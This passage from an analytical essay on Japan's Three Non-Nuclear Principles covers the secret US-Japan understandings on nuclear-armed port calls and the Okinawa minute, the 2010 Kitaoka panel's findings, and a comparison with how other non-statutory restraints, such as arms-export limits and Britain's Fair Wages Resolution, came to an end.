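None of this explains why Japan kept the non-introduction principle. Dropping it would have cost no money and broken no treaty. Japan's reliance on American deterrence was even a reason to drop it, and an advisory panel to Prime Minister Kan made that argument in the summer of 2010. In a draft that reached the press in the week of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki anniversaries, the panel questioned the wisdom of any principle that "unilaterally limits what the United States can do".

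Public aversion to nuclear weapons, which was older than the principles, is the obvious explanation for the panel's problem. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. On 1 April the House of Representatives asked the United Nations to act against nuclear weapons and the dangers of testing them. A petition begun by housewives in a Tokyo suburb grew into a national campaign. The campaign later split along party lines, but the public aversion outlasted it.

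The principles survived even a direct threat, as we would expect if that feeling protected them. Immediately after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, 80% of respondents told the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that Japan should go on observing them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which reports the poll, suggests that opposition to nuclear weapons had become detached from worries about security. That may be right, but respondents may instead have thought that American protection made a change unnecessary. Toki notes that many Japanese want nuclear weapons abolished and also see a need for the American nuclear umbrella.

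A politician who challenged the principles should also have suffered politically. The best test came in 2002. On 13 May Abe, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, said at Waseda University in Tokyo that a small defensive nuclear arsenal would not violate the constitution. Governments had taken the same legal view since the 1950s and cited policy as the reason for not having such an arsenal. On 31 May his superior, Chief Cabinet Secretary Yasuo Fukuda, compared the principles with the constitution and raised the prospect of amending both.

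Accounts differ on how far Fukuda went. In Japan Press' translation, he called amendment of the principles "likely", while Toki has him suggesting that it was possible if the public supported it. Toki's version is probably more accurate, because Japan Press was arguing against Fukuda and had reason to prefer the stronger one. On her reading, Fukuda himself was making the public-opinion argument that the principles would last as long as voters wanted them.

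The press and public severely criticised both Abe and Fukuda, but neither had to resign. Abe became prime minister in 2006 and Fukuda succeeded him in 2007. Neither tried to change the principles in office, and Fukuda promised in Hiroshima in August 2008 to keep them. Aversion to nuclear weapons is therefore consistent with the policy surviving, but it would also have led one to expect lasting damage to their careers. Politicians could suggest changing the principles and still become prime minister, but no prime minister thought it worth trying.

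Public opinion also made it harder to abandon an existing commitment, but it did much less to produce a new one. An Asahi Shimbun poll in November 2020 found 59% in favour of joining the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons and 29% against, but the government, which had boycotted the negotiations in 2017, stayed out. At the Nagasaki ceremony in 2010, Kan said that he would like to consider writing the three principles into law. The Center expected members of his own cabinet to oppose this, and no law followed. If voters' feelings had driven policy directly, Japan would probably have had both the treaty and the statute.

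Competition between parties helps explain how a diffuse feeling turned into political pressure on particular ministers. A minister who risked an afternoon of questions like Narazaki's, which Shinohara describes, had good reason to stick to the agreed sentence. On this explanation, though, the principles should have become vulnerable once the Socialists collapsed in the 1990s, and more so after the LDP's landslide of December 2012. Abe used his majorities after that victory to reinterpret Article 9 and replace the old arms-export guidelines, but he left the three principles alone.

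The explanation could still hold if Komeito took over the Socialists' role from inside the governing coalition. Komeito had helped to pass the 1971 resolution, and it governed with the LDP from 1999, except when both were in opposition between 2009 and 2012. NTI credits it with narrowing the 2015 legislation on collective self-defence, so it may have had enough leverage to protect the principles too. This is plausible, but it remains an inference because Abe never proposed changing the principles.

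Party competition doesn't explain 2010 well either. The Democratic Party of Japan was in power, and no rival party forced the outcome. A panel the party had chosen was reportedly ready to recommend reviewing the third principle, and the Center treated that recommendation as all but certain. But the panel's final report, delivered later that August, advised keeping all three principles, and the defence guidelines did the same.

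The principles seem to have lasted mainly because the third, which barred the introduction of nuclear weapons, was so easy for governments to uphold. During the Cold War, the United States never applied it to port calls, so the allies could work around it. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American ships, which largely ended the conflict between the principle and ordinary naval visits. After that, a prime minister who wanted to abandon the principle would have had to face the critics of 2002 for the sake of weapons that the United States was not asking to bring.

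The United States might still ask to send a nuclear-armed ship to a Japanese port in a crisis. On 17 March 2010, Foreign Minister Okada told a committee of the House of Representatives that the principles would not change. But if an emergency arose in which Japan could not be safe without allowing such a ship to call, he said, the government of the day should stake its fate on the decision and explain it to the public. The LDP adopted the same position when it returned to power. Prime ministers could therefore promise the third principle without qualification every August, even though the government had said in committee that an emergency might justify an exception.

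## 1960 to 2010: secret arrangements on US nuclear weapons

In March 2010, a panel of six academics told Okada that earlier governments had tolerated visits by nuclear-armed ships while denying to the Diet that the visits took place. Okada gave his answer about emergencies eight days later. The panel, chaired by the political historian Shinichi Kitaoka, had studied more than 300 Foreign Ministry documents and interviewed people involved. Its report is the fullest Japanese account of how governments departed from the third principle, and American archives fill some of its gaps.

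### What "prior consultation" covered in 1960

When Japan and the United States revised their security treaty in January 1960, they exchanged public notes on how American forces could use bases in Japan. The notes required the United States to consult Tokyo before making "major changes" in those forces' deployment or equipment, but did not mention nuclear weapons, ships or port calls.

On 6 January, Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama and Ambassador Douglas MacArthur II initialled a confidential record that applied this rule to the "introduction" of nuclear weapons but did not define "introduction". The record left the procedures for entering port unchanged, so ships still gave notice of their arrival without disclosing whether they carried nuclear weapons.

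In September 1958 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, asked MacArthur what would happen to nuclear-armed ships. MacArthur replied that the Japanese government would never raise the matter, and that if the Americans raised it, Japan would clearly refuse. Later that month Washington instructed him to get Japan to confirm that such ships could enter as before. According to his October report to Washington, he told the Japanese side only that existing procedures, including those for warships, would otherwise continue. Many years later he said instead that he had told Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi, Fujiyama and others that the United States could not consult Japan about port calls by nuclear-armed ships.

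The Japanese negotiators knew about the problem too. A Foreign Ministry draft from July 1958 would have required Japan's consent even for nuclear weapons on ships and aircraft that entered temporarily, though the ministry apparently never showed it to the Americans. In 1981 Fujiyama recalled MacArthur telling him that the United States could not reveal which ships were carrying nuclear weapons, and said the two sides had never settled the point.

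The panel concluded that the negotiators had deliberately left the question open. It rejected the explanations that the Japanese side had forgotten about the ships or misunderstood the American position. Either clear answer could have prevented the new treaty, because a yes would have outraged the Japanese public and a no would have kept the US Navy out of Japanese ports.

### Why nobody could check a ship

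In January 1958, American officials agreed that when a foreign government asked whether there were nuclear weapons on its territory, the United States would neither confirm nor deny it. The Navy treated the location of nuclear weapons as restricted information under American atomic energy law.

This policy meant the United States could not consult Japan only about the ships that carried nuclear weapons, because its requests would have revealed which ships were armed. It had to consult about every ship that could carry the weapons or about none. Japan would have had to refuse, so consulting about all of them would have closed its ports to much of the Seventh Fleet, the American fleet in the western Pacific. New Zealand turned away ships whose armament the Americans would not disclose, and its alliance with the United States stopped functioning.

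Japan could not check for itself whether visiting US ships carried nuclear weapons. Munenori Akagi, the defence chief who told the Diet in 1960 that a visit by a nuclear-armed ship would require consultation, admitted in 1981 that Japan had no authority to inspect such ships. He had already sensed in 1960 that these visits were taking place.

Japanese governments nevertheless treated the lack of consultation as proof that the ships were unarmed. On 31 January 1968 Sato told the House of Councillors he was convinced that the carrier Enterprise had brought no nuclear weapons to Sasebo, because the United States knew Japan's position and would respect the treaty. But the United States did not consult Japan about any port calls, so the lack of consultation could not show whether a ship carried nuclear weapons. The panel called answers like Sato's dishonest and said they shifted responsibility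 onto the Americans.

### What Ohira and Sato knew

A Japanese government could perhaps have claimed uncertainty until 1963. That March, Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda told the Diet that he would not let ships with nuclear warheads call at Japanese ports. Washington feared that Ikeda's cabinet had not learned how its predecessor had handled the issue. After discussions that included President John F. Kennedy, Ambassador Edwin Reischauer invited Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira to breakfast on 3 April.

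Reischauer explained that the United States took "introduction" to mean placing or installing nuclear weapons on Japanese soil. A ship that docked with nuclear weapons on board and left with them had therefore not introduced them. Ohira had no Japanese copy of the 1960 record, so Reischauer took him through the English one. Wampler (2009) describes the ambassador's cable in a collection of declassified papers for the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington.

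Reischauer reported that he and Ohira had reached a full understanding, but American officials later disagreed about whether Ohira had accepted the American reading. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote in 1972 that Ohira had confirmed that reading and that no Japanese government had challenged it since. Thomas Shoesmith, a former senior diplomat at the Tokyo embassy, told Japanese officials in 1977 that Washington no longer believed Ohira had agreed. The panel agreed with Shoesmith because Ohira had come unprepared and probably alone. Even so, the foreign minister knew from that morning what the Americans were doing and did not object.

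The Americans worked to keep it that way. In September 1964 the State Department told its embassy to convey "serious concern" to the Japanese government, and suggested using Ohira to find out how many people in the government knew about the breakfast conversation, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documents show U.S. pressed Japan in 1964 not to reverse*. That December, Reischauer apparently gave the same explanation to the new prime minister, Sato. The evidence is a later ambassador's second-hand account, but if it is right, Sato knew the American position three years before he announced the three principles.

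By early 1968, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had little excuse for not knowing that US ships were bringing nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. On 27 January, three days before Sato told a heckler in the House that he was not lying, a senior diplomat named Fumihiko Togo wrote a memo on the port calls. Togo wrote that neither country could change its position on the problem, for political and military reasons, so both had chosen not to pursue it. He recommended continuing this way until Japan's surroundings or the Japanese public's view of nuclear weapons changed significantly. Notes in the margin show that officials used the memo to brief prime ministers and foreign ministers from Sato's government to Sosuke Uno's in 1989, while the public promise to keep nuclear weapons out remained in place.

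The panel distinguished between two kinds of false answer. When ministers told the Diet that port calls required consultation, they were at least stating Japan's own interpretation, though they knew the Americans did not share it. But they also claimed that the only agreements on the subject were the public notes and the oral "gentlemen's agreement" that the government wrote down for Narazaki's committee in 1968. The panel called this claim a plain lie, because the 1960 record existed. The 1968 text left out the clause about ships entering port. Togo later dismissed the supposed oral agreement as complete nonsense, but in 1987 Nakasone still cited it in the Diet and denied ever having seen or heard of a secret one.

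The US government meanwhile broadened what it counted as a visit. In 1972 the US Navy wanted to base an aircraft carrier at Yokosuka, near Tokyo. In papers that Wampler collected, the State Department warned that even Japanese who tolerated occasional port calls would see a permanent base differently. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird refused to base the carrier there without its nuclear weapons. The carrier Midway arrived in 1973, and the US government classed its presence as "extended visits".

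### The minute of 19 November 1969

Okinawa was a different problem because the weapons there were on land. By 1967 the United States had about 1,300 nuclear weapons on the islands. President Nixon decided in May 1969 that he was prepared to remove them at the end of the negotiations if the United States could keep emergency storage and transit rights. Sato wanted to announce a nuclear-free return without signing a secret agreement.

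The Foreign Ministry tried to satisfy both leaders in the public communiqué. It drafted a promise to respect Japanese policy "without prejudice" to the American position on prior consultation, which implied that the United States could still ask to bring the weapons back. Washington did not reply for weeks. On 7 October Sato told his officials that he regretted the mistake of including non-introduction among the principles.

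Sato was by then also negotiating secretly with Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger through an academic, Kei Wakaizumi. Kissinger gave Wakaizumi the American military's conditions, which included a right to return nuclear weapons to Okinawa in an emergency after "prior notice". Wakaizumi persuaded Kissinger to change this to "prior consultation", and in exchange Kissinger added that the United States would expect a favourable response. The final text also committed the Japanese prime minister to meeting the American requirements "without delay" once consultation took place, so Sato had agreed to the weapons' return before any consultation began.

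Kissinger and Wakaizumi scripted the signing. During the summit on 19 November, Nixon was to invite Sato into a small room beside the Oval Office to look at works of art, and they would sign two copies there. Wakaizumi revealed the agreement in a 1994 memoir. In December 2009, it emerged that Sato's family had a signed copy. The Foreign Ministry had none, and the panel found no sign that Sato had told his successors about the agreement.

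### Disclosures, and a chance to revise the principle openly

The arrangement for ships depended on insiders staying silent. On 10 September 1974 Gene La Rocque, a retired American rear admiral, told a congressional hearing that in his experience any ship able to carry nuclear weapons carried them, and that ships did not unload them before entering Japanese or other foreign ports.

In response, Japan's government considered telling the truth. Foreign Ministry officials drafted a policy that would have publicly excluded simple port calls and passage through Japanese waters from the meaning of "introduction". Ohira, now finance minister, pressed for this policy, and an aide remembered him murmuring the word "introduction" to himself several times. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka raised the problem with President Gerald Ford in November, and Ford was willing to help.

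Tanaka resigned in December, and the next prime minister, Miki, dropped the plan. His foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, told the American ambassador in March 1975 that an open change would cause such anger that protesters would physically block American ships from Yokosuka and Sasebo. This is direct evidence that the silent breach lasted so long because ministers had judged that an open revision would lose them the bases as well as votes. Asked about the secret agreement many years later, Miyazawa replied that "I don't know" was the only possible answer, according to a commentary from NIDS, the defence ministry's research institute.

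Reischauer's disclosure did more damage, because he had been a very popular ambassador. In May 1981 he told the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun that the US government did not regard port calls by nuclear-armed ships as introduction. The Japanese government dismissed this as the remark of a private citizen. In polls the following month, 77% of Yomiuri Shimbun's respondents and 80% of Asahi Shimbun's said they did not believe the government was keeping the third principle.

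Takakazu Kuriyama, a senior ministry official, then proposed exempting ordinary warships from consultation, but not submarines that always carried nuclear missiles. Under his plan, the government would still uphold the principles, but would explain that in a crisis threatening the nation's survival it would make the final decision on its own responsibility. Ministers did not adopt the proposal, and the denials continued.

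### The withdrawal of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, with the Cold War over in Europe, President Bush announced the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. The withdrawal was complete by July 1992. Submarines with long-range ballistic missiles kept their warheads, but they did not routinely call at Japanese ports.

Japan had not asked for the withdrawal, and its government had not changed its policy. The third principle became accurate for ordinary port calls because the United States had changed its conduct, and the panel pointed out that the United States could reverse that change.

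The withdrawal also removed the best excuse for secrecy. Togo's memo had recommended silence until Japan's surroundings changed greatly, and by then they had changed. Yet the government still denied the agreement in April 2000, when the Communist leader Tetsuzo Fuwa confronted Prime Minister Yoshiro Mori with the contents of the 1960 record. Mori replied that no secret agreement of any kind existed and that he did not intend to investigate.

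### What the panel decided in 2010

The Democratic Party of Japan promised an inquiry before it won the August 2009 election, and Okada ordered one on his first day as foreign minister. Ministry staff searched 4,423 files and found two copies of the 1960 record. The outside panel then assessed what the documents meant.

The panel defined a secret agreement in the narrow sense as a written one, hidden from the public, that differed in important ways from what the two governments had published. A secret agreement in the broad sense also differed from the published terms, but the two sides had reached it tacitly, without a clear text. The panel applied these definitions to four arrangements, two of which concerned nuclear weapons.

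| Arrangement | What it allowed | The panel's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Port calls, from 1960 | Nuclear-armed ships could visit without consultation | Secret agreement in the broad sense |
| Korean emergency, 1960 | If North Korea attacked, American forces could fight from bases in Japan without consultation | Secret agreement in the narrow sense |
| Okinawa, 1969 | The United States could bring nuclear weapons back in an emergency | "Not necessarily" a secret agreement |
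| Okinawa land claims, 1971 | Japan secretly funded $4 million that the United States was to pay to landowners | Secret agreement in the broad sense |

The Communist Party immediately objected to the finding on port calls. Its leader, Kazuo Shii, complained at a press conference that the panel had accepted the 1960 record as genuine but had not called it a secret agreement to exempt port calls (Japanese Communist Party, 2010). The next day, a Communist member put the same objection to Okada, who answered that he did not think there had been such a promise from the start (House of Representatives Foreign Affairs Committee, 2010).

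Historians also disagree about when the agreement was made. The panel thought a tacit agreement began to form in 1960 and became firm after Reischauer's breakfast with Ohira. Shinobu (2014), in *Secret Agreement Issues in Prior Consultation System of the Japan-US Security Treaty*, concluded from both countries' archives that Fujiyama had orally accepted the exemption during the original negotiations.

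American documents give the panel some support. An internal study from the mid-1960s, which drew on MacArthur's recollections, found that the negotiators had reached "no specific understanding". A State Department memo of October 1969, in Wampler's collection, refers to a "tacit assumption" on both sides that transit was allowed. If Shinobu is right, Kishi's cabinet knowingly misled the Diet from the beginning. On either account, every government after 1963 could have known that the United States considered transit allowed.

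The panel's finding on Okinawa is the hardest to accept. It argued that Sato had probably regarded the minute as a personal undertaking that did not bind later cabinets, which is plausible, since he kept it at home. But it also argued that the minute did not go much beyond the public communiqué. The communiqué preserved only an American right to ask, but in the minute Sato promised that Japan would say yes. This looks like an important difference by the panel's own definition, and both Wampler and Akiyama call the minute a secret agreement.

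Some of the evidence had disappeared. Kazuhiko Togo, Fumihiko Togo's son and a former head of the ministry's treaties bureau, told a Diet committee that he had left his successor 58 documents on the port-call agreement in five red boxes (*Holes in diplomatic history*, The Japan Times, 2010). The panel found unnatural gaps in the files and called for an investigation, partly because a newspaper had reported that officials ordered documents destroyed before Japan's freedom of information law took effect in 2001.

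### Okada's answer on emergencies

Okada admitted that the principles might have been violated in the past and said that the government would uphold them, according to Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift* (2010). This left open what Japan would do if the United States wanted to bring nuclear weapons in again. On 11 March, a member of parliament asked him what would happen if a nuclear-armed aircraft had to land in Japan during a crisis. The ministry's record of the meeting shows that he began his answer by repeating that Prime Minister Yukio Hatoyama would keep the principles.

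In his answer to the House committee on 17 March, he went further and accepted that a future government might have to let a nuclear-armed ship dock and be accountable to the public for it. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) paraphrases the answer because Takaichi's government is considering writing its substance into the three security documents.

Okada's answer closely resembles Kuriyama's unused proposal of 1981. Unlike Sato's minute, it was public and promised the United States nothing. Okada left a future cabinet free to refuse, and told voters in advance that it might agree. But he did not say what would count as an emergency or require the cabinet to ask the Diet first.

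### What disclosure cost those responsible

Disclosure did little harm to the politicians' careers. Sato received his Nobel Peace Prize three months after La Rocque testified. Ohira became prime minister in 1978 and Miyazawa in 1991. The LDP stayed in office for twelve years after Reischauer's interview, although most voters thought it was not telling the truth about the ships. The two people convicted over the Okinawa land payments were a newspaper reporter who had obtained secret cables about the deal and the Foreign Ministry clerk who had supplied them.

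The 2010 report embarrassed the LDP, as Crowell (2010) observed in *Tokyo's Long-Held Secrets Coming Out*. The Japan Times editorial *Secret agreements to get along* (2010) concluded that LDP governments had not told the people the truth. Klingner (2010), in *Politics of Well-Known Japanese “Secrets” Risk American Nuclear Umbrella*, noted that the inquiry gave the Democratic Party a convenient opportunity to attack the LDP. Any such attack did not stop the LDP from winning more seats than any other party in the July 2010 House of Councillors election or from returning to power in December 2012.

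Timing probably explains much of this. By 2010 Kishi, Fujiyama, Sato, Ohira and Miyazawa were all dead, and American warships had not routinely carried tactical nuclear weapons for nearly two decades. The public had also assumed since at least 1981 that the ships brought nuclear weapons into Japanese ports, so the report confirmed an old suspicion about a practice that had stopped. But timing doesn't explain why voters kept the LDP in power in the years after 1981, when the ships were still coming and newspapers had printed recollections by Fujiyama, Akagi and others that made the official denials hard to believe.

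## Other restraints without a statute, and how each ended

Japan's non-nuclear principles were one of several pacifist policies that no statute required. The constitutional scholar Miho Aoi (2005), in *武器輸出三原則を考える* ("Considering the Three Principles on Arms Exports"), named five that the Diet had helped to shape. The other four were limits on arms exports, a ceiling on defence spending of 1% of national output, the rejection of collective self-defence and the ban on conscription. Japan had already dropped the ceiling when Aoi wrote. Since then, cabinets have accepted some collective self-defence and reversed the arms export limits, so of the five, only the nuclear principles and the ban on conscription remain unchanged.

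These policies were made under the same constitution and electorate as the nuclear principles, and usually by the same governing party, so how they ended helps show what was special about the nuclear case. Parliamentary votes ended two other restraints, one on Japan's use of space and one on the wages British government contractors paid.

### Arms exports

The export limits began as an internal rule of the trade ministry. In April 1967 an opposition member asked Prime Minister Sato about research rockets Japan had sold to Indonesia and Yugoslavia. Sato answered by reciting the rule, which barred arms sales to communist countries, countries under a UN arms embargo, and countries involved or likely to be involved in an international conflict. Five days later he said other exports were acceptable.

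*Japan's New Strategy as an Arms Exporter* (Kubota, 2008) traces the statement to Socialist objections to Japan's logistical support for American forces in Vietnam. The statement did little to limit that support because, as Aoi points out, goods that American forces bought directly in Japan were exempt from the export rules, even if the forces then shipped them abroad. Japanese arms makers were winning few foreign orders, so they didn't resist the limits.

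The limits became a near-total ban after an attempt to loosen them. Aircraft makers wanted to export a transport plane and a flying boat, and in January 1976 the trade minister told reporters he was willing to approve exporting the transport plane. The Diet objected, and in February Takeo Miki's government announced that Japan would restrain arms exports to all other countries too.

Officials enforced this policy through export licences, which the law requires for arms sales to any destination (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Japan's Policies on the Control of Arms Exports*). It was illegal for a company to export arms without a licence, but the cabinet could change the principles without breaking the law.

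In 1981 the Diet learned that a steel company had sent part-finished gun barrels to South Korea without a licence. That March, both houses passed resolutions that noted the existing policy and asked the government to handle exports strictly and carefully and to improve its controls. The New Japan Women's Association (2026) says in *武器輸出全面解禁につよく抗議し、撤回を求めます* ("We strongly protest the full lifting of the arms export ban") that the resolutions passed unanimously, but wrongly describes them as calling for a total ban.

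Less than two years later, Yasuhiro Nakasone's government exempted transfers of military technology to the United States, without asking either house to change its resolution. Junichiro Koizumi's government exempted joint work on missile defence in 2004. In December 2011 a government led by the Democratic Party of Japan gave general permission for joint weapons development with partner countries. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom (2012), in *武器輸出三原則の緩和に断固反対し、撤回を求める決議* ("Resolution firmly opposing the relaxation of the Three Principles on Arms Exports"), objected that earlier governments had at least made exceptions one at a time.

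Governments of both main parties wanted to loosen the ban on arms exports, as Heigo Sato (2014) notes in *From the "Three Principles of Arms Exports"*. The economic reason, according to Shiraishi (2014) in *The Three Principles on Arms Exports*, was that Japan's arms makers depended on orders from the defence ministry, which bought fewer items as equipment became more expensive. Foreign partners and customers could keep the factories going.

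The April 2014 replacement kept the name "Three Principles" but no longer required an exception for exports that met its conditions. It also narrowed the rule on countries in conflict. The current text, the Government of Japan's *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026), defines a "party to a conflict" as only a country against which the UN Security Council is taking measures over an armed attack, a definition that excludes most countries at war.

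In practice, finished equipment still had to fit one of five categories: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. On 21 April 2026 Sanae Takaichi's cabinet removed that limit, allowing exports of fighter jets, missiles and destroyers. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japan lifts ban on lethal weapons exports* that sales are for now limited to 17 countries that have signed transfer agreements with Japan. The National Security Council, a committee of ministers, must approve the sales. The government said it would not offer lethal weapons to countries at war, but conceded that it might make exceptions.

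The Diet did not vote on the change. The government showed its draft to senior LDP members on 6 April, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Retrospectively Notify Diet of Arms Export Decisions*. Jiji Press' *Opposition Calls for Prior Notification to Diet over Arms Exports* reports that a week later three opposition parties asked the government to notify the Diet in advance of exports above a certain value. The text the cabinet adopted provides for notifying the Diet only after the council has approved an export.

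A photograph in Xinhua's *Japan officially eases arms export rules* (2026) shows protesters outside the prime minister's office five days before the decision. In a national survey that June and July, 53% of respondents said the government should keep the ban or reconsider its policy. In the same survey, 76% supported the non-nuclear principles, according to Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026). The government has not reversed the decision. By November it was considering a further revision that might remove the reference to the non-nuclear principles from the arms export document, according to an Asahi Shimbun report cited in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026).

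Komeito, a coalition partner wary of arms exports, seems to have been a stronger check than public opinion or the 1981 resolutions. It was in government when the cabinet adopted the 2014 rules. It left the coalition in October 2025, and the five-category limit ended six months later.

### The 1% ceiling on defence spending

On 5 November 1976 Miki's cabinet decided that annual defence spending should not exceed 1% of gross national product. The ceiling was a guideline that applied "for the time being", but it was a single number that any newspaper could check against the budget.

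Nakasone tried to abandon the 1% ceiling on defence spending in 1985 but backed down after members of the LDP, including former prime ministers, resisted. He tried again after the party's landslide in the July 1986 general election. The budget his cabinet drew up that December put defence spending at 1.004% of output. In January 1987 the cabinet replaced the ceiling with a spending total for a five-year defence plan and promised to respect the spirit of the old decision.

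Only ministers had to agree to drop the ceiling, though the Diet later passed the budget that exceeded it. Opposition parties protested, but a proposed sales tax caused far more public anger that spring, so it is hard to tell how much voters minded the change.

Defence spending stayed close to 1% for more than thirty years after the ceiling was dropped. The opposite happened with nuclear-armed ships, where the stated rule outlasted Japan's adherence to it. Either the 1% figure had become a habit or the ceiling had never been the main restraint on spending. Tight budgets and the American security guarantee could explain the low spending on their own. Governments moved clearly above 1% only after December 2022, when Fumio Kishida's cabinet set a target of 2%.

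### Space for peaceful purposes

In May 1969, as Japan was setting up a national space agency, the House of Representatives resolved that the country should develop and use rockets and satellites only for peaceful purposes. The government told the Diet that "peaceful" meant non-military. This was stricter than most space powers' reading of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, under which military satellites are allowed. The Diet also wrote "peaceful purposes" into the law that created the agency.

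The strict meaning became awkward once armed forces everywhere relied on satellites. In February 1985 the government wanted the navy to use an American military communications satellite. The defence minister read out a unified government view that the armed forces could use satellites of a kind already in general use, and others with equivalent functions. The House did not vote on this interpretation, and the wording of its resolution did not change.

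The new reading allowed more as satellite technology spread. After North Korea fired a missile over Japan in August 1998, the cabinet decided that Japan would build its own reconnaissance satellites. It could present them as consistent with the resolution because commercial satellites were starting to take similarly detailed pictures. The first two went into orbit in 2003.

The Basic Space Law of May 2008 settled the matter openly by requiring Japan's space activities to contribute to national security, while still following international treaties and the pacifist spirit of the constitution. Members of the LDP, Komeito and the Democratic Party sponsored the bill together. They needed cross-party support because the opposition controlled the House of Councillors. The Communists and Social Democrats voted against it, but there was little wider protest.

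The House never rescinded the 1969 resolution, but a minister's statement was enough to loosen it in 1985. Changing the space agency's own statute required a bill, and the phrase "peaceful purposes" stayed there until the Diet amended the statute in 2012.

### The Fair Wages Resolution

Britain's House of Commons used a resolution to influence how private companies paid their workers, without passing a wage law. A House of Lords committee had recently exposed "sweating", in which subcontractors worked people very hard for very little pay. The government was the country's largest buyer of contracted work, and competition for its contracts was fierce, so a company that paid normal wages could lose to one that paid less.

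In February 1891 Sydney Buxton, a Liberal in opposition, proposed that every government contract should require normal wages and hours "under penalty". The Conservative government offered its own text, which left out the penalty and the hours, and the House of Commons passed it unanimously. *Government Contracts*, in Hansard, the official record of British parliamentary debates, gives both versions.

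The resolution required ministers to put a wages clause in their contracts. A company that signed a contract accepted the clause and was legally bound by it, even though the resolution itself had no legal force. Buxton thought contractors would comply because losing the chance to bid again would cost them more than they could save on wages. He expected workers and trade unions to act as "watch-dogs" and report those who cheated. London's county council and school board had already used similar terms for two years, and he said no contractor had objected.

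Ministers had only a political duty to follow the resolution. Hansard records that in March 1893, after a change of government, a member asked the Speaker whether it bound the new Parliament and the new ministers. The Speaker replied that there were no penalties for breaking it and that the question was for the House to decide. Departments kept using the clause under governments of both parties. The House passed a stronger version in 1909, and in 1939 a minister said that all government supply contracts with British firms included it (Hansard, 1939).

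The clause had loopholes. George Isaacs, the Labour minister who introduced the 1946 version, had been a printing union official and described several from experience. Some employers paid less than the going rate but counted a free cup of tea towards wages. Others paid properly on the government job and cut the pay of people doing other work. Complaints went to the departments that had awarded the contracts, and Isaacs said their officials had not stopped such evasions.

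The 1946 resolution addressed these problems (full text in Hansard, 1946). Contractors had to pay the wages that employers and unions had negotiated for their trade or, failing that, the general level in similar firms. The rule covered everyone in a workplace used for the contract. To join the list of firms invited to bid, a company had to give an assurance that it had already complied for three months. Contractors were also responsible for their subcontractors' compliance and had to display the resolution at work. An independent tribunal, rather than the buying department, would settle disputes.

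The main employers' confederation had agreed the text with the unions and the wartime coalition government. Employers who already paid negotiated wages had a commercial reason to support it, because it stopped competitors from underbidding them by paying less. Local authorities copied the principle, Parliament wrote it into several Acts, and a 1949 international labour convention reused its wording.

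Margaret Thatcher's government wanted individual employers and their workers to settle pay. In December 1982 her employment secretary, Norman Tebbit, asked the House of Commons to rescind the Fair Wages Resolution. He said workers and unions had brought only 65 claims between 1946 and 1975, of which 13 succeeded at least in part. Claims rose to 570 in 1978, which he blamed on workers using the resolution to get round national pay restraint. Tribunal awards were not directly enforceable in law, though Tebbit agreed it would be odd for the government to keep hiring a company that ignored one. This account comes from Hansard's *Fair Wages Resolution*.

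The small number of claims could mean that the resolution did nothing, or that companies obeyed it to keep their contracts. An opposition member argued that companies were obeying it, and admitted that nobody could measure the effect. The building employers' federation gave better evidence when it opposed rescinding the resolution entirely and wrote that it had helped to support the industry's wage agreement. Employers had little reason to defend a rule on wages unless it was also restraining their competitors.

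The international convention delayed the government because Britain could withdraw only during a set period once every ten years, and Tebbit said the House could not rescind the resolution while Britain remained a party. He gave notice of withdrawal in September 1982. The House then voted 300 to 235 to end the resolution from 21 September 1983. The unions objected strongly, but the Conservatives won the June 1983 general election with a larger majority.

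Once the resolution was gone, the government could remove the terms as easily as it had added them. The Ministry of Defence told contractors that the standard conditions no longer applied and removed separate minimum pay and holiday terms from its cleaning contracts, according to Hansard (1984).

### How these cases differ from the nuclear principles

| Restraint | Instrument | Lifespan | What ended it | Who had to vote | Public reaction |
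|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms exports | Government statements of 1967 and 1976; resolutions of both houses in 1981 | 47 years, to 2014; limits on lethal weapons lasted to 2026 | Exceptions from 1983, then new principles | Cabinet only | Protests in 2026; 53% wanted the ban kept or the policy reconsidered |
| 1% ceiling | Cabinet decision | 10 years, to 1987 | New cabinet decision | Cabinet; the Diet passed the budget | Opposition protests, overshadowed by a tax dispute |
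| Peaceful use of space | House of Representatives resolution | 39 years, to 2008 | New reading in 1985, then a statute | Both houses, for the statute | Little protest |
| Fair wages | House of Commons resolution, applied through contracts | 92 years, to 1983 | Rescission | House of Commons | Unions and building employers opposed it; the government won re-election |

All four restraints ended, so they are better evidence of how such promises fail than of how often they fail. They also weaken some explanations for the nuclear principles' survival. Both houses passed unanimous resolutions on the arms export limits, but a cabinet made the first exception within two years. Most people also appear to have opposed the 2026 change, so majority support is not enough to protect a policy either. Support for the nuclear principles is broader and may be more intense, but no government had tested it by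 openly changing them.

These restraints differ most clearly from the Three Non-Nuclear Principles in who wanted them to end. Arms makers wanted export orders, the armed forces wanted money and satellites, and Thatcher's government wanted wages to be set more freely. No Japanese industry stood to profit from letting American nuclear weapons into the country, and after 1991 the United States was not asking to bring them in.

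The other restraints also came up in routine public decisions about budgets, satellites and contracts. When one became inconvenient, a government usually had to announce an exception or a new interpretation. Japanese governments could avoid this with nuclear-armed ships because the United States never disclosed which ships carried the weapons. That secrecy probably helped preserve the wording of the third principle. If ministers had needed to approve each port call in public, they might have had to add an exception decades ago.

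The Fair Wages Resolution lasted longest. Many of the companies it bound wanted to keep it because it bound their competitors too, and the Japanese restraints lacked that kind of support.

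## 2022 to December 2026: the third principle under review

### From nuclear sharing to a prime minister who wanted change

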